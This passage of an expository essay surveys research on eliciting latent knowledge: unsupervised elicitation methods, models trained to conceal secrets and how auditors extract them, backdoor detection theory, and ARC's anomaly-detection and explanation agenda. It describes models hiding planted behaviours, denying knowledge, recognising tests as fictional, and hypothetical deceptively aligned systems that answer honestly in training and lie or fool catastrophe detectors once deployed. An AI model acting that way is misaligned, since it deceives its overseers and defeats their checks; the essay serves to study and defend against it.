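| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
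| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not given |

Ordinary annotators supplied the reference labels for the third task, and the other tasks used the correct answers. The experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for the maths problems and models with 70 billion for the next two tasks. Before any training, these models often did no better than guessing. The results were so close to those from training on real labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a leak and had a co-author repeat the work on a different model with separate code.

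Researchers also tested ICM on a commercial scale. They used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

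The blog task comes closest to a question that people can't check. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time, 20 percentage points below the model. Wen and colleagues could still grade the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. The model therefore had an ability that the people lacked, and the method brought it out without their help. But everyone understands the question, and the answer is a single word. The task partly tests the first of ARC's conditions and doesn't test the second.

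ICM works only for concepts that stand out to the model. When the researchers decided to prefer whichever poem mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Its score, like the CCS loss, doesn't favour the truth over what a person would believe. ICM's good result on misconceptions shows that popular errors didn't stand out to the model more than the truth did. But a well-informed person would give the same answers, so the result can't show that the truth stood out more than that person's opinion.

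Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They used a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. In this method, the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier guesses. They also tested probes that use no labels, and a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger.

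In their first test, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and school maths problems with one right and one wrong solution each. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when stray punctuation was added to a random solution, and by less than 2 when its tense was changed. They suggest that agreement is more noticeable to the model.

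The effect was stronger with statements from a fact-checking website. Although the prompt was about whether each statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, which is a small-scale version of ARC's baseline strategy. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes based on principal component analysis.

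The methods also had difficulty when dangerous examples were rare. They had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons got an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. In a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the maths. Combining several probes, or mixing the two kinds of training, helped only in some cases.

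Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. A developer who uses these methods for lack of trustworthy labels has nothing to check the results against. Without such labels, the blog task would have looked just as successful if the model had been sorting the posts by some other feature.

### Secrets that researchers planted

Developers can also train a model to use a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this in three ways in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word. Another follows a hidden, Base64-encoded instruction in the prompt but won't disclose it. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. The second is a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the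 others are versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The secret word and the user's gender never appear in the training data, so the models had to infer them.

A smaller model, the auditor, then has to guess the secret. In the harder test, someone has asked for the secret directly and usually received a refusal, which contains no clue. Writing the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and letting the model continue helped the auditor most. Another method was to have the model write the user's next message, since its secrecy training applied mainly to its own replies. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Also asking for it in another language improved the results considerably.

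Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a question without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves these methods little to find. They looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word in an earlier draft of the paper, because the training data contained little besides conversations about the word, which biased the activations towards it everywhere. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat. They caution that secrets a model learns during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network and harder to extract.

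*AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to 56 language models that have planted behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model with a set of tools. It did best with black-box tools, which only send text to the model and read the replies, and the most useful ones had other models write varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several tools that did well on their own did little for the agent. The training method made a large difference to the results. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the audits harder.

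Whether black-box tools succeeded depended on the kind of secret. Asking a model to complete "My secret is:" works if the secret has a name or short description. If a predictor represents the compromised camera as many small correlations, even a willing model may have no good way to complete the sentence. These experiments test whether auditors can overcome a model's reluctance to say something it could say, but ARC's hard case can arise without any reluctance.

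A more direct method is to train one model to translate another's activations into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) names two such methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, and proposes an alternative in which a second persona inside the original model describes what the model knows. A model trained to decode activations is the nearest practical equivalent of ARC's reporter. If its developers trained it only on questions they can answer, a direct translator and a human simulator would still fit the training data equally well, as they do for ARC's reporter.

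*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make use of a model's skill at simulating evaluators. During training, the developers vary the quality of the oversight and tell the model how good it is. At deployment, they ask for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. This might well correct ordinary human carelessness. But the training can include only oversight that somebody can provide, and nobody can provide an ideal evaluator's oversight. ARC's breaker raised the same problem with the observer who checks all 100 known weaknesses in the camera software.

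### How much of what a model knows has a name?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activity that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words that the model produces, at that point or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects a general readiness to say a word and not the needs of one sentence. If *h* is an activation, *J* the average effect of its layer on the final layer, and *W* the matrix that the model uses to turn final activations into scores for words, the readout is

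softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where "norm" rescales the activation and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words for any point in the model's processing. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main results on two other Claude models.

The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the model reads a protein's raw sequence, the list indicates the protein's biological function. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the list before the model had named a sport. After they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered that it had been thinking of rugby.

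They then tested whether these directions are special or just one of many places where the model stores a concept. They recorded the activation for a concept just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with a change of the same size, had this result in 5% of trials. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped it from affecting the word directions in later layers.

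In ordinary text, about 25 word directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge can be expressed in words. Much of the remaining variance appears to come from routine information about grammar and position in the text, and a piece of knowledge can be important without accounting for much variance.

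A better clue to the hard case comes from an experiment in which the model used a fact without the word for it appearing in the readout. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. "Adjective" did appear, while the model was still reading the same passage, if the question was which part of speech would come next. So the model can put some of what it uses automatically into a form it can report when a question requires it. An honest reporter would need to do the same for the facts behind a forecast. But English already has the word "adjective", and the model had presumably seen it many times.

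Gurnee and colleagues also tested the model after removing the most active word directions. On problems that require combining two facts, its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when they removed them over the widest range of layers. The removal had little effect on judging the mood of a text, answering multiple-choice questions or picking answers out of a passage, and it left most predictions of the next word in ordinary documents intact. These results are encouraging for knowledge that a model reasons with step by step, but less so for the SmartVault, whose predictor has to forecast, because much forecasting evidently doesn't pass through anything the model is ready to output.

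The lens can't show how much alien knowledge a model contains. It describes every activation with words from the model's vocabulary, and its basic form uses only words that are single tokens, so a concept with no word for it can't appear directly. The lens also detects what a model is disposed to say, which may be false. The word "safe" could appear in the readout only because the model is about to tell the vault's owner that the diamond is safe.

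The lens has nevertheless revealed knowledge that did not appear in a model's replies. In one model with a planted tendency to please biased reward models, the readout contained "reward" and "bias". In another, with a planted tendency to write malicious code, it contained "secretly" and "trick". During alignment tests, the readout sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. Nobody had planted the knowledge that the tests were fictional, but the researchers could recognise it because they had written the tests.

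### What would count as a human simulator?

In all these experiments, somebody had the answer available. Roger and colleagues wrote the robber's code, Cywiński and colleagues chose the secrets, and Wen and colleagues could look up who had written a blog post. Researchers can make such a test harder with a design called sandwiching, to which Mallen and colleagues compare their own. The method being tested may use only the judgements of non-experts, and experts then grade it. Sandwiching still covers only knowledge that some people can check, and the experts' knowledge comes in human concepts by definition.

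Experiments could still find a human simulator within these limits, because one can exist for familiar concepts too. Low accuracy wouldn't be enough to identify it. Suppose a reporter faces 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, and a person with the same evidence would get 600 right and 400 wrong. A human simulator would get 600 right, but so would a poor reporter that makes 400 mistakes at random. The human simulator would agree with the person on all 1,000 questions, while the poor reporter would agree on only about 520 (360 that both get right and 160 that both get wrong). To be convincing, an experiment would have to train the reporter on cases where the person was always right, then show that its errors on new questions match the person's.

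The experiment would also need evidence that the model had the truth available, for instance from a probe trained with the correct answers, and the researchers would have to change what the person can see without changing the facts. If they tell the person that the camera has a certain weakness, and the reporter's answer about the diamond changes although the diamond hasn't moved, the reporter is tracking the person's beliefs.

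None of these experiments meets all three requirements. The probes in the later layers of quirky models came close to meeting the first two, since they followed Bob's mistakes while the activations still contained the truth. Mallen and colleagues, using correct labels, found the truth in those activations almost as easily as in Alice's contexts. But Bob's mistakes were the model's own output, so a probe could match them without modelling what anyone would conclude from the evidence. In the stories about forged profits, the probes favoured the fakes, but Roger and colleagues attribute this only to some feature that happened to point the wrong way. The methods that followed a character's agreement in the maths problems may have detected it directly from the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own experiments with Alice.

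It is well established that a method can learn to track something other than the truth, even when the concepts are familiar and the training labels are correct. There is less evidence for the specific mistake ARC fears, which is that the reporter will simulate a human. Most of the methods tested were linear probes, which are too small to simulate a person unless the model has already done so, and many of the models were also small. We can therefore infer little about larger reporters from the fact that these experiments didn't find a full human simulator.

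Researchers could run the test above on a current model, with experts who know of a flaw in the evidence and non-experts who don't. Extending the test to unfamiliar concepts is harder, because meeting the second requirement, showing that the model had the truth available, then becomes part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Somebody would have to recognise the truth in the model's own terms.

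## How did the problem reorganize ARC's research?

Paul Christiano was looking for ways to supervise very capable AI systems long before ELK had a name. He worked on debate and amplification and, starting in 2020, on imitative generalization. None of these removed the obstacle that a model would contain knowledge people had no way to read, and during 2021 he came to treat this as a separate problem.

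When the ELK report appeared in December 2021, Christiano and colleagues forecast significant progress by the end of 2022. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year and a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

ARC also asked outsiders for ideas through a prize contest in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals. It awarded between $5,000 and $20,000 to each of 32 proposals and $1,000 to each of another 24, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but ARC grouped many of the entries into a few strategies and described a bad reporter that would defeat each one. One strategy was to reward the reporter for telling a second AI things that help it with some task, since a human simulator would leave out whatever people can't see. But a bad reporter could still earn the reward by giving the answers a person would believe and hiding the useful information in its choice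 of words.

By the end of 2022, ARC had dropped the penalties on reporters and was working almost entirely on a vaguer idea from the end of the ELK report, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent.

### The normal reason

ARC described the new approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The approach starts from a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. In these cases, the predictor's forecasts follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different camera angles are consistent, and the image hardly changes from one frame to the next.

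ARC asks how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce the pattern. It sets aside the explanation that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and reality has this pattern. A simple predictor may produce the pattern because it represents objects whose properties last over time, while one that simulates physics may do so because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC calls such an explanation *π*.

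Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but *π* no longer explains it, because the atoms did not stay in place. The picture is the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica, *π* would not explain the picture. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here a very large disturbance happened to put back an identical arrangement. ARC suggests that we could plausibly define an action as not stealing the diamond if it keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

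With this approach, developers need trusted cases, an explanation of what happens in them, and a test of whether the same explanation holds in a new case. They don't have to choose between two reporters that agree on every label, find the predictor's equivalent of the word "diamond", or label a case that people can't judge.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the general form of this test. Let *f* be a number that depends on some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. Let *D* be the trusted inputs and E[*f*] the average of *f* over them. Given a new input *x\**, the question is how much of

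*f*(*x\**) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on *D*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. MAD looks for unusual processing, so a strange photograph can pass if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary one can fail.

### One glider or two

ARC gives an example in Conway's Game of Life, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) report whether their cell is alive. An agent can send in gliders from the edge of the grid. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 4 × 50 = 200 steps to get from one sensor to the other. In every trusted case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both.

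Let *f* be 1 when the sensors fire 200 steps apart and 0 otherwise, and suppose this happens in 2% of the trusted cases, so E[*f*] = 0.02. On a new input, the model predicts that it will happen, so the deviation to explain is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If one glider crosses the grid, the normal explanation covers its path from the first sensor to the second and accounts for the whole 0.98. If two gliders happen to hit the two sensors with the right timing, the normal explanation gives no reason to expect the second sensor to fire, and the 0.98 remains unexplained. A method that could tell these cases apart could choose actions that clear a path and send one glider along it, and reject actions that only reproduce the sensor timing.

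ARC considers this an easy instance of ELK because it sees little reason to expect a human simulator to be simpler than a direct translator here. Training a classifier on labelled examples should work. The challenge is to separate the cases using only the normal explanation, in the hope that the same method will work where there are no labels.

ARC also proposed tests on real models. In one, a language model may have a character in a story answer a factual question wrongly, either because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character would lie. A method given only examples of the first kind should flag the second. Another test uses backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model and can trigger with a particular input. Backdoors are artificial, but researchers can easily check whether a method has detected one. ARC expected such tests to be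 better targets for experiments than ELK itself, because existing models provide hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK.

MAD might also catch deceptive alignment. For example, a video predictor whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might predict honestly in training in order to survive and then, once deployed, give false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. Its outputs in training vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while the false forecasts result from a change in its strategy. If MAD could detect that change, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

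### A clever defence looks like tampering

Real explanations consist of many reasons, and a few trusted cases may contain tampering that nobody noticed. ARC's proposed algorithm therefore doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad. Developers choose a small number *ε* that they believe is larger than the share of bad reasons in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − *ε* of the pattern might be the complete set of good ones. If at least one such set fails to explain a new case, the system treats the case as suspect.

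Here is an invented breakdown for the vault:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% |
| The lock stops the thief | 25% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.5% |
| The alarm scares the thief off | 0.4% |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.1% |

With *ε* at 1%, a set must cover 99% of the cases. Every such set includes the guard, so a case that depends on the guard passes. A set can leave out tampering, so a case that depends on tampering raises a warning. A set can also leave out the alarm, so a case that depends on the alarm raises a false warning. Lowering *ε* to 0.2% fixes this, because a set must then cover 99.8% of the cases, and a set without the alarm covers only 99.6%. ARC considers errors of this kind mild and manageable.

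It gives more weight to a different error, flagging good plans. If nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a robber also departs from the normal reason. The method might flag it just as strongly as a fake picture, and the owner would lose the creative plans that made the AI worth using.

ARC's tentative remedy uses two sensors. The diamond rests on a pressure plate, and when it is safe, the plate and the camera both give normal readings. With a clever defence, both readings are still normal because the diamond is safe. A robber who fakes the readings bypasses that common cause. The algorithm would look for the earliest point where the histories of the two readings meet in normal cases, and check whether the new case also passes through it. ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

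David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later raised a counterexample about the explanation itself. Much of what happens in the world has no short explanation except that somebody competent wanted it to happen. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are paid to put it there, though few customers could describe the supply chain. Similarly, the explanation for the vault could be that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond. This is true both in the trusted cases and when the AI tampers with the cameras, so relying on it would mean accepting both. Matolcsi didn't see where ARC would draw the line between goals that an explanation may mention and goals that it has to break down further.

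### What an explanation might be

All of this depends on a notion of explanation that nobody had. ARC wanted explanations that were weaker than proofs but that a computer could still find and check. Even for a predictor that simulates physics, nobody expects to prove from its weights that a diamond present at one moment will usually be there at the next. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, also from 2022, set out ARC's first attempt. The resulting notion is the heuristic explanation, a formal but unproven account of why a model's weights produce a behaviour.

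An argument for the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, shows the kind of reasoning ARC has in mind. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If we presume that whether *n* is prime is independent of whether *n* + 2 is, both are prime for about one *n* in 190. The sum of these chances over all numbers grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians find arguments of this kind convincing, though nobody has proved the conjecture.

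The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. This fact alone overturns the estimate, since it leaves 2 and 3 as the only such pair. ARC wants explanations that work this way, starting from a presumption that things are unrelated and correcting it as someone points out connections. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had developed causal scrubbing, which ARC thought might provide a different notion of explanation for the same purpose.

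Late in 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into defining explanations and another third into using them for MAD. The remaining problem was finding explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple, intuitive reason to think it possible. ARC still saw reasons for optimism. In the known examples where its search methods fail, gradient descent probably couldn't learn the direct translator even with correct labels, so perhaps no approach to ELK would work there. And if finding explanations were the only obstacle left, ARC would have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic problem.

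The forecast was for significant progress by the end of the year. By then, ARC had replaced a long list of failed strategies with one research programme, though it admitted that it had no adequate definition of the programme's central term. This was arguably significant progress in understanding the problem, but it was not much progress towards a method that anyone could run.

### Backdoors and rare outputs

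ARC's 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies backdoors through a theoretical game. An attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. A defender then sees an input and has to say whether it is the trigger. If a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that class. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning. But under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient defender can protect all circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that its code reveals nothing about the trigger.

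ARC treats a backdoor as a model of deceptive alignment, in which the trigger represents the moment when a system recognizes a chance to act against its developers. The result for circuits suggests that studying a finished network may not reveal such a moment.

Low probability estimation is another application of heuristic explanations, though it doesn't involve ELK directly. It means estimating how likely a model is to do something so rare that it may never happen in testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests before then will show the bad behaviour.

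Knowing how a model works can greatly reduce the number of samples such estimates need. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each of which holds once in a million cases, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

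ARC tested several methods for estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, produce a rare output. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than plain sampling, but not better than methods that search for inputs that cause the output. In theory, such a search can fail. For example, if a model will misbehave only when it sees a particular solution to a cryptographic puzzle, it may be impossible to find such an input, but one could still estimate how often a random input would contain the solution.

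### One idea at the root

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, published by Jacob Hilton in October 2024, is built around a diagram with the goal of aligning future AI systems at the top. Two problems support that goal, ELK and alignment robustness, which means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want in situations unlike its training. Heuristic explanations are at the bottom and support both, through low probability estimation and through methods such as MAD that distinguish between mechanisms. The diagram presents ELK as one of two uses for heuristic explanations, a more basic tool, whereas three years earlier everything else had seemed to depend on ELK.

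Dmitry Vaintrob, a critic who came to the field from mathematics, liked much of the research but objected to what Hilton had put at the bottom of the diagram. He argued that a theory of which parts of a system we may treat as independent is useful, but is not the same as a principled way to decide which interpretation of a network is correct. He compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata. Anyone can draw arrows from a favourite idea to major scientific problems, but the arrows don't show that the idea is a sound basis for solving them. Vaintrob wanted ARC to start from real networks. He asked, for instance, what the right independence assumption would be for the random texture of a cat's fur in an image model, and said that ARC had no guess.

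Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that his answer did not fully rebut it. He separated ARC's beliefs into stronger and weaker versions. He was comfortable defending the view that explanations should be mathematical objects instead of stories told in words. He considered basing them on independence a reasonable best guess, but one ARC shouldn't be committed to. He thought the detailed rules ARC had proposed for heuristic estimates were probably too specific, and that in hindsight ARC had spent too much time on them.

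His main argument for mathematical explanations comes directly from ELK. A capable AI will have concepts that people have no words for, so a method that relies on stories will fail in the worst case. Vaintrob agreed that the final explanations would be complicated and unfamiliar. He thought researchers were more likely to reach them by working up from interesting examples, as physicists had done with the mathematics of magnets, than by guessing their form in advance.

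### Facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi published his account of the agenda in 2025, in three posts that ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended to readers who wanted to understand the objections. He worried most about facts that a model picks up from its data. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama". The full explanation includes an election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network, so ARC would have to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if ARC accepts too many patterns this way, someone could also record "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact about the data, and that could conceal deception.

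ARC planned at the time to use a scoring rule to choose which facts to explain with a limited amount of computation. Matolcsi illustrated the difficulty with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting them. A better explanation would derive both facts from gravity. If the scoring rule rewards that, the search may use all its computation rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never reach the part of the network responsible for any deceptive planning.

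Matolcsi also doubted that ARC's approach could handle AIs that succeed by running code or searching the internet, because an explanation of their success has to cover things outside the network. ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much information about the outside world as the model does, but Matolcsi never understood how ARC could make that precise. He became very sceptical that the full plan would work, though he thought it might produce a useful practical technique.

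Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its mind on the central points. ARC had once thought it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now expects to explain everything that happens inside a well-defined computation, and to accept unexplained facts only from data about the outside world. There it prefers the simplest facts from which the model's behaviour follows, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts gives no reason to accept it.

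He also thought the budget problem had mostly gone away. ARC no longer wants a separate explanation for each behaviour that someone considers important. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for a single explanation of roughly the same size that a computer can use to answer typical questions about the network. This answers Matolcsi by making the plan more ambitious. The new plan is clearer than the old one, and people will find out sooner if it fails, but nobody has such an explanation for a language model.

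### Competing with sampling

The change followed from a more concrete goal ARC adopted in 2025. The usual way to find out how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs. ARC wants to do at least as well, with the same amount of computation, by studying the network's weights. Its matching sampling principle is the claim that this is always possible.

Let *θ* be the parameters of a model, *π* an explanation no longer than roughly the length of *θ*, and *ε* the error that someone is willing to accept. The principle says that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every *θ* an explanation, such that the estimator

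- takes no longer than about 1/*ε*² runs of the model
- has a squared error of at most *ε*² times the variance of the model's output
- is mechanistic.

Sampling meets the first two conditions. With *ε* = 0.01, it means running the model 10,000 times and taking the average. The third condition rules it out. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the available explanation implies that a model's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2³⁰ possible inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2³⁰, or about one ten-millionth, because the explanation doesn't connect those 100 inputs to the rest. It may give 1 only if someone supplies an explanation of why the output is always 1. This is an awkward way to estimate an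 average, but it suits a model that behaves well when observed and may not otherwise.

An estimator that can't use sampling as a shortcut can sometimes use a circuit's structure instead. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and outputs "yes" 49% of the time, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. But given an explanation that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

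The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation *π* could simply state the average. ARC closed it by having the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the model, so that *π* could not be tailored to the question. Another version also requires that someone be able to find the explanation. For each algorithm that trains a network, there must be a second algorithm that builds the explanation during training, in a similar amount of time. ARC says that doubling the cost of training would be a small expense compared with avoiding catastrophe, whereas the ELK report had allowed only a slight increase.

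The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running any inputs through it. They describe the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants and work out how each layer changes them. The lowest cumulants measure the units' average activations and how those activations vary together, while higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

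For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while their best method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² when the permitted error is small enough. They proved this for polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with a more common activation function, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. ARC has since opened a contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on these algorithms.

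The result shows that reading a network's weights can beat running the network, which is not obvious for a function with hundreds of inputs. However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no knowledge to elicit or plans to hide, and the general rules for networks of its type are enough to explain it. ARC's explanations need to work for trained networks, and Christiano acknowledged in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks in its collection of tiny test models.

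### Watching the network learn

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote in his own name, describes the plan that grew out of this work. Developers would record each new piece of structure that appears in the network during training. They would turn these records into advice for an estimator, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

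Monitoring training is meant to avoid the cryptographic obstacle from the backdoor paper. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. A neural network is a program, so if its weights ended up scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such weights, but a method held to a worst-case standard must handle them if they are possible. An observer who watches the weights change can note each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it, and so doesn't have to unscramble anything.

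This also answers the ELK report's counterexample to debate and amplification, in which a fact about transistors was impractical to explain. In Winer's account, whenever the model learns a fact, that fact also goes into the estimator's advice. His example is a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. Even if only the model has learned this, an estimate of the harm from its plans should take it into account. The overseer would keep up with the model by learning alongside it, and nobody would have to put the fact into words. Winer agrees that this is loosely like training a second model that is honest by construction.

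How to record structure is much less clear. Winer's best guess involves short descriptions of how a network could have come about. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and all its weights follow from a random seed and a few pages of code containing the games' rules and a learning algorithm. But running that code means repeating the training, so useful advice would have to include longer descriptions that run faster. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

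### Abandoned, deferred or absorbed?

Winer lists five ingredients for the plan: mechanistic estimators, a way to detect structure and turn it into advice, a way to handle real-world data, something to align the model to, and MAD, which he marks as optional. ELK is not on the list. He writes that nobody has turned MAD into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to articulate how it would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well.

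Christiano gave a similar account later in 2026, when he came back as ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, and he thinks this is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, and he gives this less than even odds. He says in a footnote that explanations should also help developers define goals in terms of the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind MAD. He adds that ARC has spent little time on this recently because the "fundamental bottleneck" will probably be finding explanations at all.

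ARC's new plan includes part of ELK. It calls for an overseer that learns everything the model learns, using similar compute, which ARC sought in the ELK report but couldn't find. ARC has deferred the question that the report began with, whether the diamond is really there. In *Competing with sampling*, that question becomes whether a model could fool the catastrophe detector, a separate AI system that examines the model's outputs. The paper concedes that a smarter model could find ways to do so, but it leaves this problem mostly out of scope and concentrates on estimating how often the detector would raise an alarm.

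Suppose ARC had a perfect estimator for the SmartVault. Christiano suggests using it to estimate how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated. If a robber leaves a fake diamond that an inspector would recognise, the estimate is high and the owner rejects the plan. If no investigation could ever reveal the theft, the estimate is low and the plan goes ahead. Both estimates are correct, but they only predict what people would find, so the estimator misses an undetectable theft just as a human simulator with an excellent inspector would. Christiano acknowledges this gap, but thinks that reliable answers to such questions, including what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment, would provide most of what ARC wants. To get the rest, researchers would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of observations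 instead of the observations themselves.

ARC has not abandoned ELK, but its current plan has the weakness that ARC once pointed out in debate and amplification. If everything in the plan except MAD worked, the owner would still not know whether the camera footage is accurate, so success on the present agenda would not solve ELK. The order of work still makes sense, because there is no point in deciding how to use explanations that nobody can find.

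*Returning to ARC* estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models efficiently and automatically, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to predict behaviour that sampling can't reach. They do not include telling a real diamond from a convincing picture of one. Christiano thinks that if the bets fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
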